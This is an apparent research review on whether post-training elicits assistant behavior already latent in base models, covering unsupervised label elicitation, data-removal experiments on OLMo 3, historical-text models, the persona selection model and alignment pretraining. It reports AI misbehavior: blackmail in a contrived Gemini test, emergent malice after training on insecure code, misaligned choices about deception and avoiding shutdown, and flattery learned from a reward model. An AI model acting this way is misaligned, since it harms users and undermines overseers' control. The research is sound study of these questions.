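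Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings that Wen's team had confirmed, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would require correct labels to locate it.

They also found that the TruthfulQA experiment leaked information about the correct labels. Its consistency rule requires two answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their correct labels match. For example, one question is about the largest European city that does not host its national government, and the listed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule makes the model label all four alike, so a model that recognizes London as a capital also gets Saint Petersburg right. Some of the 90.9% therefore came from the correct labels. The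 rules for GSM8K and Alpaca do not have this problem, since they use only the solutions' final answers and the fact that two responses cannot each be better than the other.

The most important finding for the selection view is that supervised training gained more from extra data than unsupervised training did. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct or human labels improved by about 10 points, while their unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some collapsed to near chance. The researchers did not test ICM at this size. They conclude that large supervised runs probably teach the model something new, while small ones mainly draw out what it already knows. Matching supervised training on 2,000 examples is therefore a fairly low bar.

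### From labels to an assistant

Wen and colleagues trained assistants in two versions of their experiment. In the first, Claude 3 Haiku labeled 6,000 comparisons from the data used to train Anthropic's public Claude 3.5 Haiku, judging which response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers trained a reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest of the nearly 400,000 comparisons, and trained a second reward model on the whole set. They then used RL against the second reward model to train the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model into an assistant. According to a reward model that Anthropic used in production, this assistant won 60% of comparisons with one whose reward model was trained on human labels.

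The revised experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet's base model to label 5,000 comparisons. These were too long to fit into one prompt, so the researchers fine-tuned the model instead of prompting it. They divided the comparisons into groups, trained the model on the labels of all but one group, and had it relabel the remaining group. Where labels conflicted, they kept the one the model was most confident about and adjusted the others to match. They repeated this for every group over several rounds.

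They trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-quality human labels, and then trained an assistant against each with 250,000 episodes of RL. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants' answers to prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark for testing reward models. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, up to 2.5 times as fast on chat.

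Wen and colleagues suggest that human labels are especially good for mathematics and code, where answers are clearly right or wrong. Tests of the reward models support this. With 5,000 comparisons, the Sonnet reward model trained on ICM's labels averaged 79% accuracy, below the one trained on human labels. On two hard parts of the benchmark, covering chat and mathematics, most reward models were near chance, but the one trained on human labels reached 66%. The annotators evidently supplied some information that the base model could not.

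By the same measure, all 5,000 human labels could have conveyed no more information than about 100 words of English. Replacing them with the base model's labels had little effect on the assistant's average score. This is good evidence that the base model already had a workable concept of a helpful and harmless answer, although it could have learned that concept from any conversations with other assistants in its pretraining data.

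However, the scores come from a single reward model, which Anthropic built to rate assistants for production. The two assistants' similar scores don't show that users would rate them similarly.

### How this differs from the self-sample test

The paper does not say who wrote the answers that Claude 4 Sonnet compared. They were production data, and developers often collect such comparisons from existing assistants. If Anthropic did so here, both answers in each pair came from an assistant. The reward model would then have learned to tell better assistant answers from weaker ones, using examples that a base model might rarely write.

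The starting point for RL is clearer. In their summary of the first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen and colleagues say they began with the Haiku 3.5 base model. The revised version says its models are base models unless otherwise stated, so the assistant presumably started from one there too. If so, the assistant wrote its own answers, which the reward model scored, and never copied the production answers.

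But RL keeps sampling from the updated model, so after 250,000 episodes the training answers may be far from anything the base model would write in practice. The experiment therefore gives no direct support to the first premise of the self-sample test, that the base model could already produce its training answers. It shows that a base model can supply the judgments for post-training, but not that it can supply the behavior.

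A closer test would run the self-sample test with ICM as the filter and randomly chosen answers as the control.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun". The poem with the word always counted as the better one. Llama 3.1 70B had to judge which poem was better without being told about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

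Llama has the concept of the sun and could have sorted the poems correctly if prompted to. But nothing linked the sun to a poem's quality. Wen and colleagues call a concept salient when the model already associates it with the task, and ICM can find only salient concepts.

This limits what a base model can contribute to its own post-training. It may judge helpfulness well, because people discuss helpfulness in many kinds of text. But it cannot infer a developer's particular choices, such as which political topics DeepSeek-R1 should decline to discuss, so someone has to state those in the prompt or supply them through labels. The post announcing the work, also titled *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, acknowledges that ICM offers limited control over the resulting behavior and so still needs human input, such as a task description or a constitution.

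A reader who tried the method on everyday moral dilemmas reported in the comments that the labels separated restraint and self-care from assertiveness and duty. That is a reasonable way to sort dilemmas, but it differs from sorting right from wrong.

### When another feature is more prominent

A method that finds whatever concept stands out can find the wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). CCS searches a model's activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation get confident, opposite values. Truth has this property, but so do many other features. In their experiments, CCS could sort statements by whether a character in the prompt agreed with them.

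Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability addresses the problem because it requires more than logical consistency. ICM did far outperform CCS, which reached only 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because if a set of statements divides neatly into left-wing and right-wing, labels based on political leaning predict one another just as well as labels based on truth.

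Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with base models from the Llama 3.1 family. In place of ICM, they used the simpler method of feeding predictions back into the prompt, which had produced labels of similar accuracy. They also used CCS and several other methods.

In one experiment, the models had to pick the correct solution to a GSM8K problem from two options, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. It usually fell by less than 5 points when one of the solutions had extra punctuation, and by less than 2 with a change of tense.

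Another experiment used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the task in the prompt was to judge whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method, including the stand-in for ICM, produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual accuracy. The task description had fixed the meaning of "harmless" in the four-claim example, but here it was not enough to override a more prominent feature.

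The same could happen when a base model judges answers for an assistant. A preference for answers that agree with the user would be coherent and easy to predict, and a reward model trained on it would produce an assistant that flatters users. The methods' confidence was also about as high for political opinions, which have no correct label, as for solutions to mathematics problems. Many choices between two assistant answers are also matters of opinion. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check against.

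### Coherence as regularization

It is still puzzling that a model can become more accurate without new information about what is correct. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the answers' joint probability under a model, which is the sum of each answer's log probability given the answers before it. A more coherent set is also more compressible. One with a coherence of −100 takes about 100 bits to describe.

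In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Everyone else chooses mustard or some other sauce for burgers, and ketchup or some other sauce for fries, with 17.5% in each of the four combinations. Mustard ties with "some other sauce" as the most popular choice for burgers at 35%, and ketchup does the same for fries. Choosing the most popular sauce for each food separately would therefore miss the most probable pair, which is mayonnaise on both at 30%.

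Preferring compressible answers is a form of regularization, a standard way to stop a model from fitting accidents in its data. Suppose someone knows the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of a set of answers on those N questions differs from its accuracy on all questions by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where χ is the coherence. For answers that take 100 bits to describe, with N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the difference is at most about 10 percentage points. Qiu and colleagues prove that a particular lower bound on worst-case accuracy is highest when the model used to measure coherence is the closest available approximation to the source of the correct answers. For language, they argue, that is a pretrained model.

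On this account, the missing supervision comes from pretraining, which fits the selection view. But the formula divides by the number of known answers, and ICM has no known answers. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining data can replace them, but give a heuristic argument, not a proof. They also caution that the method with the best worst-case bound may not work best in practice, and they did not compare it with other forms of regularization.

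ICM closely resembles the method in the theory, but it conditions each label on all the others, not just on earlier ones. This can make a large difference. Suppose only 1% of people used mayonnaise on both foods, with the other 99% split evenly among the four remaining combinations. The most coherent answer would now be one of those four, but mayonnaise would still have the highest mutual predictability, since each mayonnaise answer predicts the other with certainty. ICM can therefore give a higher score to answers that predict one another perfectly, even when the model assigns the whole set a very low probability.

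Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that coherence could lead to a consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model gives low coherence to answers that contradict its training data, but they leave open whether this is enough to identify the correct answers.

Their own experiment shows that more optimization can lower accuracy. They applied their method to GSM8K problems with a small post-trained model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In the best setting, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in each run's best round, usually about halfway through, averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers.

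## Assistant behavior that appears without examples of it: OLMo 3

The earlier experiments varied who chose the training answers and how carefully. A more basic control removes the examples of a behavior to test whether the choice matters at all. If the model still picks up the behavior, a successful self-sample experiment doesn't show that the filter caused that behavior.

### Removing the examples that seemed responsible

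Rosser and Lee tried this in 2026 with OLMo 3 7B, the model in which Wang and colleagues had found that opening with "Okay" nearly doubled accuracy. They call their starting point a base model, but it had been through mid-training. They ran a scaled-down version of the developer's supervised fine-tuning, using about 25,000 examples, or 1% of the full set, to train a small add-on to the model.

They picked seven behaviors that the fine-tuned model showed more than the starting model did:

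- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- favoring the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

Each behavior had its own 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

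For each behavior, Rosser and Lee ranked all the training examples by how much they seemed to contribute to it, using four methods. In the simplest, a language model scored each example. The second used a probe, a small classifier, to look for the behavior in the model's internal activations. The third checked whether fine-tuning had shifted the activations on an example in the same direction as on questions that bring out the behavior. The fourth used gradients to estimate how much each example had influenced the model's answers.

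They then removed the 10% or 25% of examples ranked most responsible for a behavior, repeated the fine-tuning, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. For six of the seven behaviors, targeted removal generally reduced the behavior no more than random removal did. About 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", but removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type either.

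When the probe chose the examples to remove, the model cited ethical frameworks less often, but only because the fine-tuning had failed to turn it into an assistant. The model also scored like the starting model on all the other behaviors.

The ranking methods might have been too weak to find the right examples, so Rosser and Lee tested them on a case with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misaligned on unrelated questions, with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each method to remove half of the total. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to 13.9% with random removal, 2.7% with the probe and zero with the language model's scores.

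The methods can therefore find a cause that is easy to recognize and makes up half of the data. Finding one scattered in small traces over 25,000 examples is much harder, so the control does not rule out that the methods missed such a cause.

### Training on coding problems only

Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the same starting model on only one category of the data, coding problems. The resulting model still leaned liberal and presented both sides of an issue. It also used bold type and validated feelings, though to a lesser degree. It did not refuse more often than before the training.

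Refusal was also the only behavior that targeted removal reduced. When the researchers took the examples that the probe or the language model had ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding problems, refusal came back. The model therefore learned to refuse from particular examples.

### A persona already present, or a signal spread thinly

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the other behaviors. Fine-tuning may teach them through faint signals spread over all the data, so that no removable group of examples is responsible. Alternatively, the mid-trained model may already contain one or more assistant personas (characters with consistent traits). Training on any part of a persona's behavior would then bring out the rest.

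To compare these explanations, they checked how often the mid-trained model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant. It did so 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after their fine-tuning and 98% for the developer's released model. They then looked only at the usable answers and, separately, tried starting the model's reasoning with "Okay". In both cases, the mid-trained model's behavior was closer to the fine-tuned model's, and for some behaviors the difference disappeared.

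| Behavior | Does targeted removal beat random removal? | After training on code only | Difference left after these adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, ethical frameworks, liberal lean, China-friendly | No | Appears | Little or none |
| Bold type | No | Appears, but weaker | Some |
| Validating feelings | No | Appears, but weaker | Some |
| Refusing and redirecting | Yes | No increase | Some |

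The results for the four behaviors in the first row are fairly good evidence for the persona explanation. When the mid-trained model happened to answer like an assistant, it showed these behaviors about as much as the fine-tuned model did. Fine-tuning mainly made it answer like an assistant more often.

Validating feelings fits less well. In another test, the researchers cut off the released model's answers just before a behavior appeared, then had both that model and the mid-trained model continue them. The results suggested that fine-tuning had taught two behaviors, refusal and validating feelings. Yet removing the most relevant examples reduced only refusal. A signal spread through the data would explain why validation did not decrease.

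The coding data could carry such a signal because other assistants wrote the answers. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* identifies them as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two post-trained reasoning models. Even an explanation of a sorting algorithm may contain traces of how those models usually respond. Training the checkpoint on its own coding answers would help separate the two explanations, because those answers would not contain another assistant's habits.

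The study is also limited to one model family and a short training run, after which the model gave a usable answer only about half the time. With 100 questions per behavior, the study would miss small effects.

### Instruction following from unlikely training data

In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues showed that a model trained only on poems would also write recipes. They also tested several other kinds of training data, using Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024. OLMo's developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining. The table shows how often each model won against a version with ordinary instruction tuning, where 50% would mean equal quality.

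| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Varied answers without their questions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematics word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on answers alone cannot teach a model which answer belongs to which question. Hewitt and colleagues suspected that base models can already match answers to questions, so they measured how often a model gives a question's real answer a higher probability than a good answer to some other question. The OLMo base model did so 74.5% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 74.3%. For Llama-2-7B, the rates were 80.4% for the base model and 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version.

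A base model can therefore match questions with answers and still not answer, because some other kind of continuation is more probable than either answer. Raising the probability of answers in general is enough for the model to produce answers that match the questions. Some answers in the training data open by restating the question, which might have helped, but removing most of these restatements left OLMo's result almost unchanged.

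Models trained on narrow datasets imitated their training data on similar prompts, as might be expected, but behaved more like general assistants on other prompts. The model trained on mathematics problems used that dataset's notation for similar problems. It answered most other questions normally, except that it often ended with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data do.

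Hewitt and colleagues' results support the same point without any training. They applied three hand-written rules to Llama-2-7B, and when they removed the rule that makes the model more likely to stop, its win rate fell from 24.4% to 10.4%. That rule changes the model's probabilities only slightly, but ending an answer at the right point is a large part of what makes the output look like an assistant's.

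These methods still fall short of ordinary instruction tuning. With a win rate between 10% and 30%, the model usually gives the worse answer, so the choice of training data affects quality even when it isn't needed to get the model to answer.

### Consequences for filtered samples

A model trained on filtered samples of its own output may behave like an assistant because training shifted it toward answering in general. Which samples the filter chose may have mattered little. CodeQwen improved after training on programs that had failed their tests, which fits this explanation.

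Rosser and Lee's results suggest that most of a mid-trained model's usable answers to political questions would be balanced even without a filter for balance. So if a researcher trains the model on only its balanced answers and finds that it now presents both sides, the filter for balance may not be the cause. Keeping any usable answer might have had the same effect, and at a usable-answer rate of 14.5%, that already amounts to 2.8 bits of selection.

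A better control here would keep every answer that responds to the question and then stops, whatever its content. Random selection would not settle this, because a random sample of a base model's output is mostly unusable text. If the stricter filter does no better than the looser one, the researcher has recovered the behavior but has not shown that selecting for it was necessary.

For refusal, the content of the samples seems to matter more. A base model can write refusals. Hewitt and colleagues lowered the probability of words such as "I" and "We" because Llama-2-7B used them to decline requests for no good reason. But training has to teach the model which requests to refuse, and coding problems contain no information about that. If anything, a long series of answered requests suggests a character who always helps.

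### Removing answers and replacing them

The content of training answers may still matter for other behaviors. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied traits that a fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash has and fine-tuned OLMo 3 lacks. Gemini often doubts that the year is 2026, and it sometimes resorts to blackmail in a contrived test.

The team trained Gemini 3 Flash's pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data, varying only the source of the answers. Both traits appeared when the answers came from the post-trained Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were OLMo's original training answers. When the answers came from other assistants, the trained model's scores roughly followed those assistants' scores.

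The researchers then looked at 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts had almost no effect on the doubts about 2026, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's answers with OLMo's removed the doubts. The same two changes to 540 role-play prompts had the same effects on blackmail.

So replacing a small set of answers can make a large difference even when deleting them does not. After deletion, similar hints in the remaining data seem to be enough to produce the same behavior, whereas replacements directly show the model a different behavior on the same questions. This may be part of the reason Rosser and Lee's removals failed, and their result does not show what rewriting the examples would have done.

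Filters on a model's own samples do some of both. A pass-or-fail filter that rejects every answer to a question removes that question from the training set. Choosing the best of several answers replaces a typical answer with a better one, so it may influence behavior more. But all the candidates come from the same model, so the filter can only replace a habit with an alternative the model already writes sometimes.

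A third trait, the negative emotion Gemini expresses when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, followed a different pattern. It decreased when the team switched to OLMo's prompts. Changing who wrote the answers made little difference, so the choice of prompts can evidently matter as much as the choice of answers.

### How much mid-training had already supplied

If the persona explanation is right, one likely source of the persona is the instructions and reasoning traces in OLMo 3's 100 billion tokens of mid-training data. That data included Tülu 3, an earlier collection of instruction data that the developers reused for the fine-tuning set. The "base" model had therefore already been trained on many examples of assistant behavior, some of them closely related to the examples that Rosser and Lee removed.

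The checkpoint from before mid-training gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, and starting its answers with "Okay" did not help. Even so, with four times as much fine-tuning, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviors. Removing examples of a behavior reduced it somewhat more than it had after mid-training, especially for validating feelings. Training on a single category of data also brought out less of the assistant behavior that full training produced.

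This suggests mid-training had strengthened the persona and tied its traits more closely together. The effect of removal is hard to interpret, though, because the models that showed less of a behavior were often worse assistants overall.

The two rates correspond to 2.8 and 7.4 bits of selection. With 16 samples per question, the chance of getting at least one usable answer would be about 92% at the higher rate and 9% at the lower one. Sampling could therefore produce usable answers even before mid-training, although Rosser and Lee describe that checkpoint as "completely incapable of acting as an assistant". If they tested about 700 responses from it, as they did for the later checkpoint, then 0.6% is only about four answers, so the true rate is uncertain.

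The test format may also have put the earlier checkpoint at a disadvantage. The test seems to build on reasoning traces, which the mid-trained model had seen, while ordinary web pages have no reasoning section. The earlier checkpoint might have done better with a plain question-and-answer template or a few worked examples.

What a successful self-sample test would show depends on the checkpoint. Success after mid-training would show that a short selection step can complete a process the developers had already begun. Only the checkpoint from before mid-training could show what ordinary text had supplied, and even then the interpretation would depend on what ordinary text now contains.

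### AI-written text on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated how much of the web AI has written or edited. They sampled more than 5 million pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for pretraining, and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. The share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. Since January 2025 it has grown by about 8 percentage points a year.

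Most of the growth is on obscure sites. The share of pages is 27.5% in the least connected group of websites and 11.6% in the most connected group, so a developer's filters may change the proportion that reaches a model. The share of tokens may also differ from the share of pages.

This also measures AI text in general, not conversations with chatbots. A shop's AI-written product description can teach a model the tidy tone of an assistant without showing it how to answer a question or decline a request. But because recent crawls contain AI text, developers can no longer treat them as a record of how people wrote before assistants existed, even if they add no instruction data of their own.

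### Models trained only on older text

The cleanest way to exclude chatbot text from training data is to use only text from before chatbots existed. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, mostly from digitized library books.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a check on user-assistant exchanges for subjects that became important only after 1999. Luo and colleagues wanted to turn a model into an assistant without adding modern language. They argue that filtering out modern facts is not enough, because modern style and word choice remain. They therefore limited each answer in their training data to words from a particular historical passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

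When asked about historical events from before 1914, the base model gave correct information that was not already in the question 6.1% of the time. After fine-tuning on 1,000 such examples, the rate rose to 20.5%. The examples are unlikely to have contained many of those facts, so most of the gain probably came from training the model to state what it had already learned.

The resulting model, TypewriterLM, was still a weak assistant. On 376 everyday requests that a model of its period could plausibly answer, it won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller historical model trained on answers from modern assistants. GPT-1900 is a weak baseline, since it followed only 15.4% of explicit instructions on a separate test under strict grading. TypewriterLM's score on that test was not significantly different.

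More training data did not help much. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the base model to write questions for existing historical answers, then used it to produce about 288,000 question-answer pairs. A model trained on those pairs won only 42.0% of comparisons with GPT-1900.

Modern models also had some influence, since Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers and a language model helped choose which answers to keep. The pretraining data also contained a few later facts, partly from volumes of journals that began before 1913 and continued after it. These influences seem too small to explain the link between questions and answers, so the experiment is reasonable evidence that a model can learn that link without reading about chatbots.

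In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger historical model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. They first fine-tuned it on questions and answers made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. Then they had it answer new prompts and trained it towards the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated higher. During this second stage, its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

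The model wrote its own training answers in that stage, but a modern assistant judged them. The assistant's influence showed in a smaller version of the model, which came out of the process writing in numbered or bulleted lists. Levine and colleagues finished by training the model on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, so the final model is not a test of what old text alone can supply. They hope to use historical base models as judges instead. Combined with training on the model's own answers, that would come close to a self-sample test with no chatbots involved.

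### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic developed the idea of a pre-existing persona into a general account in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a language model learns during pretraining to predict what many kinds of speaker would write, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then makes one character, the Assistant, more likely and refines its traits. They note that the idea is older than their paper, which collects the evidence and discusses how far the idea applies.

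The account predicts how training a model on one kind of answer will affect its other answers. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that request. A model trained to put security flaws into ordinary code can start to express a wish to harm people, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. When the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the same answers don't suggest malice, and training on them doesn't have this broader effect.

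This fits the OLMo results. A clear, patient solution to a coding problem suggests a familiar kind of helpful AI system, and a model trained on it picks up that system's other habits too. It also explains why the content of the answers sometimes matters a lot and sometimes very little. Replacing one helpful answer with another barely changes the implied character, but replacing it with one that sabotages the user's code changes it a lot.

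*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some support from inside the models. It identifies a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant character. This direction also exists before post-training, where it promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. Post-training seems to hold models near one end of it only loosely, because emotional conversations or questions about the model's own nature can make them drift away.

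Marks and colleagues also report evidence that post-training adds something new. In one study they cite, just under 1% of a model's internal features were specific to the post-trained version. Such features often relate to refusal, false information, the model's emotions or the markers of the dialogue format. Refusal was also the exception in the OLMo experiments.

Post-training can also affect text outside the Assistant's part of a conversation. In one test, a user offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, and the model had to complete the user's message with the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability. If post-training had only selected a character to speak in the Assistant's turns, it should not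 have changed how the model predicted the user's coin flip.

Marks and colleagues are unsure which of several views of the language model and the Assistant is closest to the truth. In one, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In another, post-training adds a simple mechanism that switches between personas, which can serve a goal that no single persona has. In a third, often drawn as a monster behind a mask, the model itself has goals and only plays the Assistant. A self-sample test could not decide between them, because all three are compatible with the same training answers and the same behavior on ordinary questions.

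They also treat the claim that post-training only draws out existing abilities as an open question. Models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining data, which supports the claim, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to learn from scratch, which counts against it. They expect the claim to become less accurate as developers use more computing power for post-training.

The salience limit that affected the labels a base model chose probably applies to personas too, because a persona can supply only traits that the model already associates with it.

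### Changing what the base model reads about AI

If post-training draws on characters from pretraining, changing how AI systems appear in the pretraining data should change the resulting assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens.

One version used ordinary data. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text that mentioned AI or described hostile intelligent machines, which it found in 9.3% of the pretraining data. Two more versions used the ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents, including news articles, stories and research papers. These documents showed AI systems behaving well when the stakes were high for one version, and behaving badly for the other.

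The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in short scenarios about topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown. There were two sets of questions, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those in only one of them. The figures are the percentages of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the documents | Situations not covered |
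|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| AI-related text removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Tice and colleagues post-trained every version the same way, first on more than 2 million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action less often on the first set, 9% of the time compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

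This is stronger causal evidence than the OLMo study could provide, because the researchers changed the pretraining data and kept post-training the same. It shows that an assistant's choices can depend on the text about AI systems in its base model's pretraining data.

This is weaker evidence for a coherent persona. The first set had about 2,800 synthetic documents for each question, so the models may have learned which kind of option to pick in such scenarios. They also did well on situations the documents did not cover, which counts against simple memorization, but both sets use the same two-option format and come from writing about AI safety. The models never had to carry out a task, and the researchers could afford only one training run per version.

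After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary data, which doesn't fit a simple account of personas. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. If so, how often a behavior appears in a base model's samples is not always a good guide to how the finished assistant will behave.

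GPT-5 Mini and several other post-trained models wrote the synthetic documents, so the documents also brought outside information into the base model. They did not have to be present throughout pretraining, since adding them only in the last 1% of base-model training led to 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were included from the start. Checkpoints from just before and just after that last 1% could both be called base models, but a self-sample test might give very different results for them.
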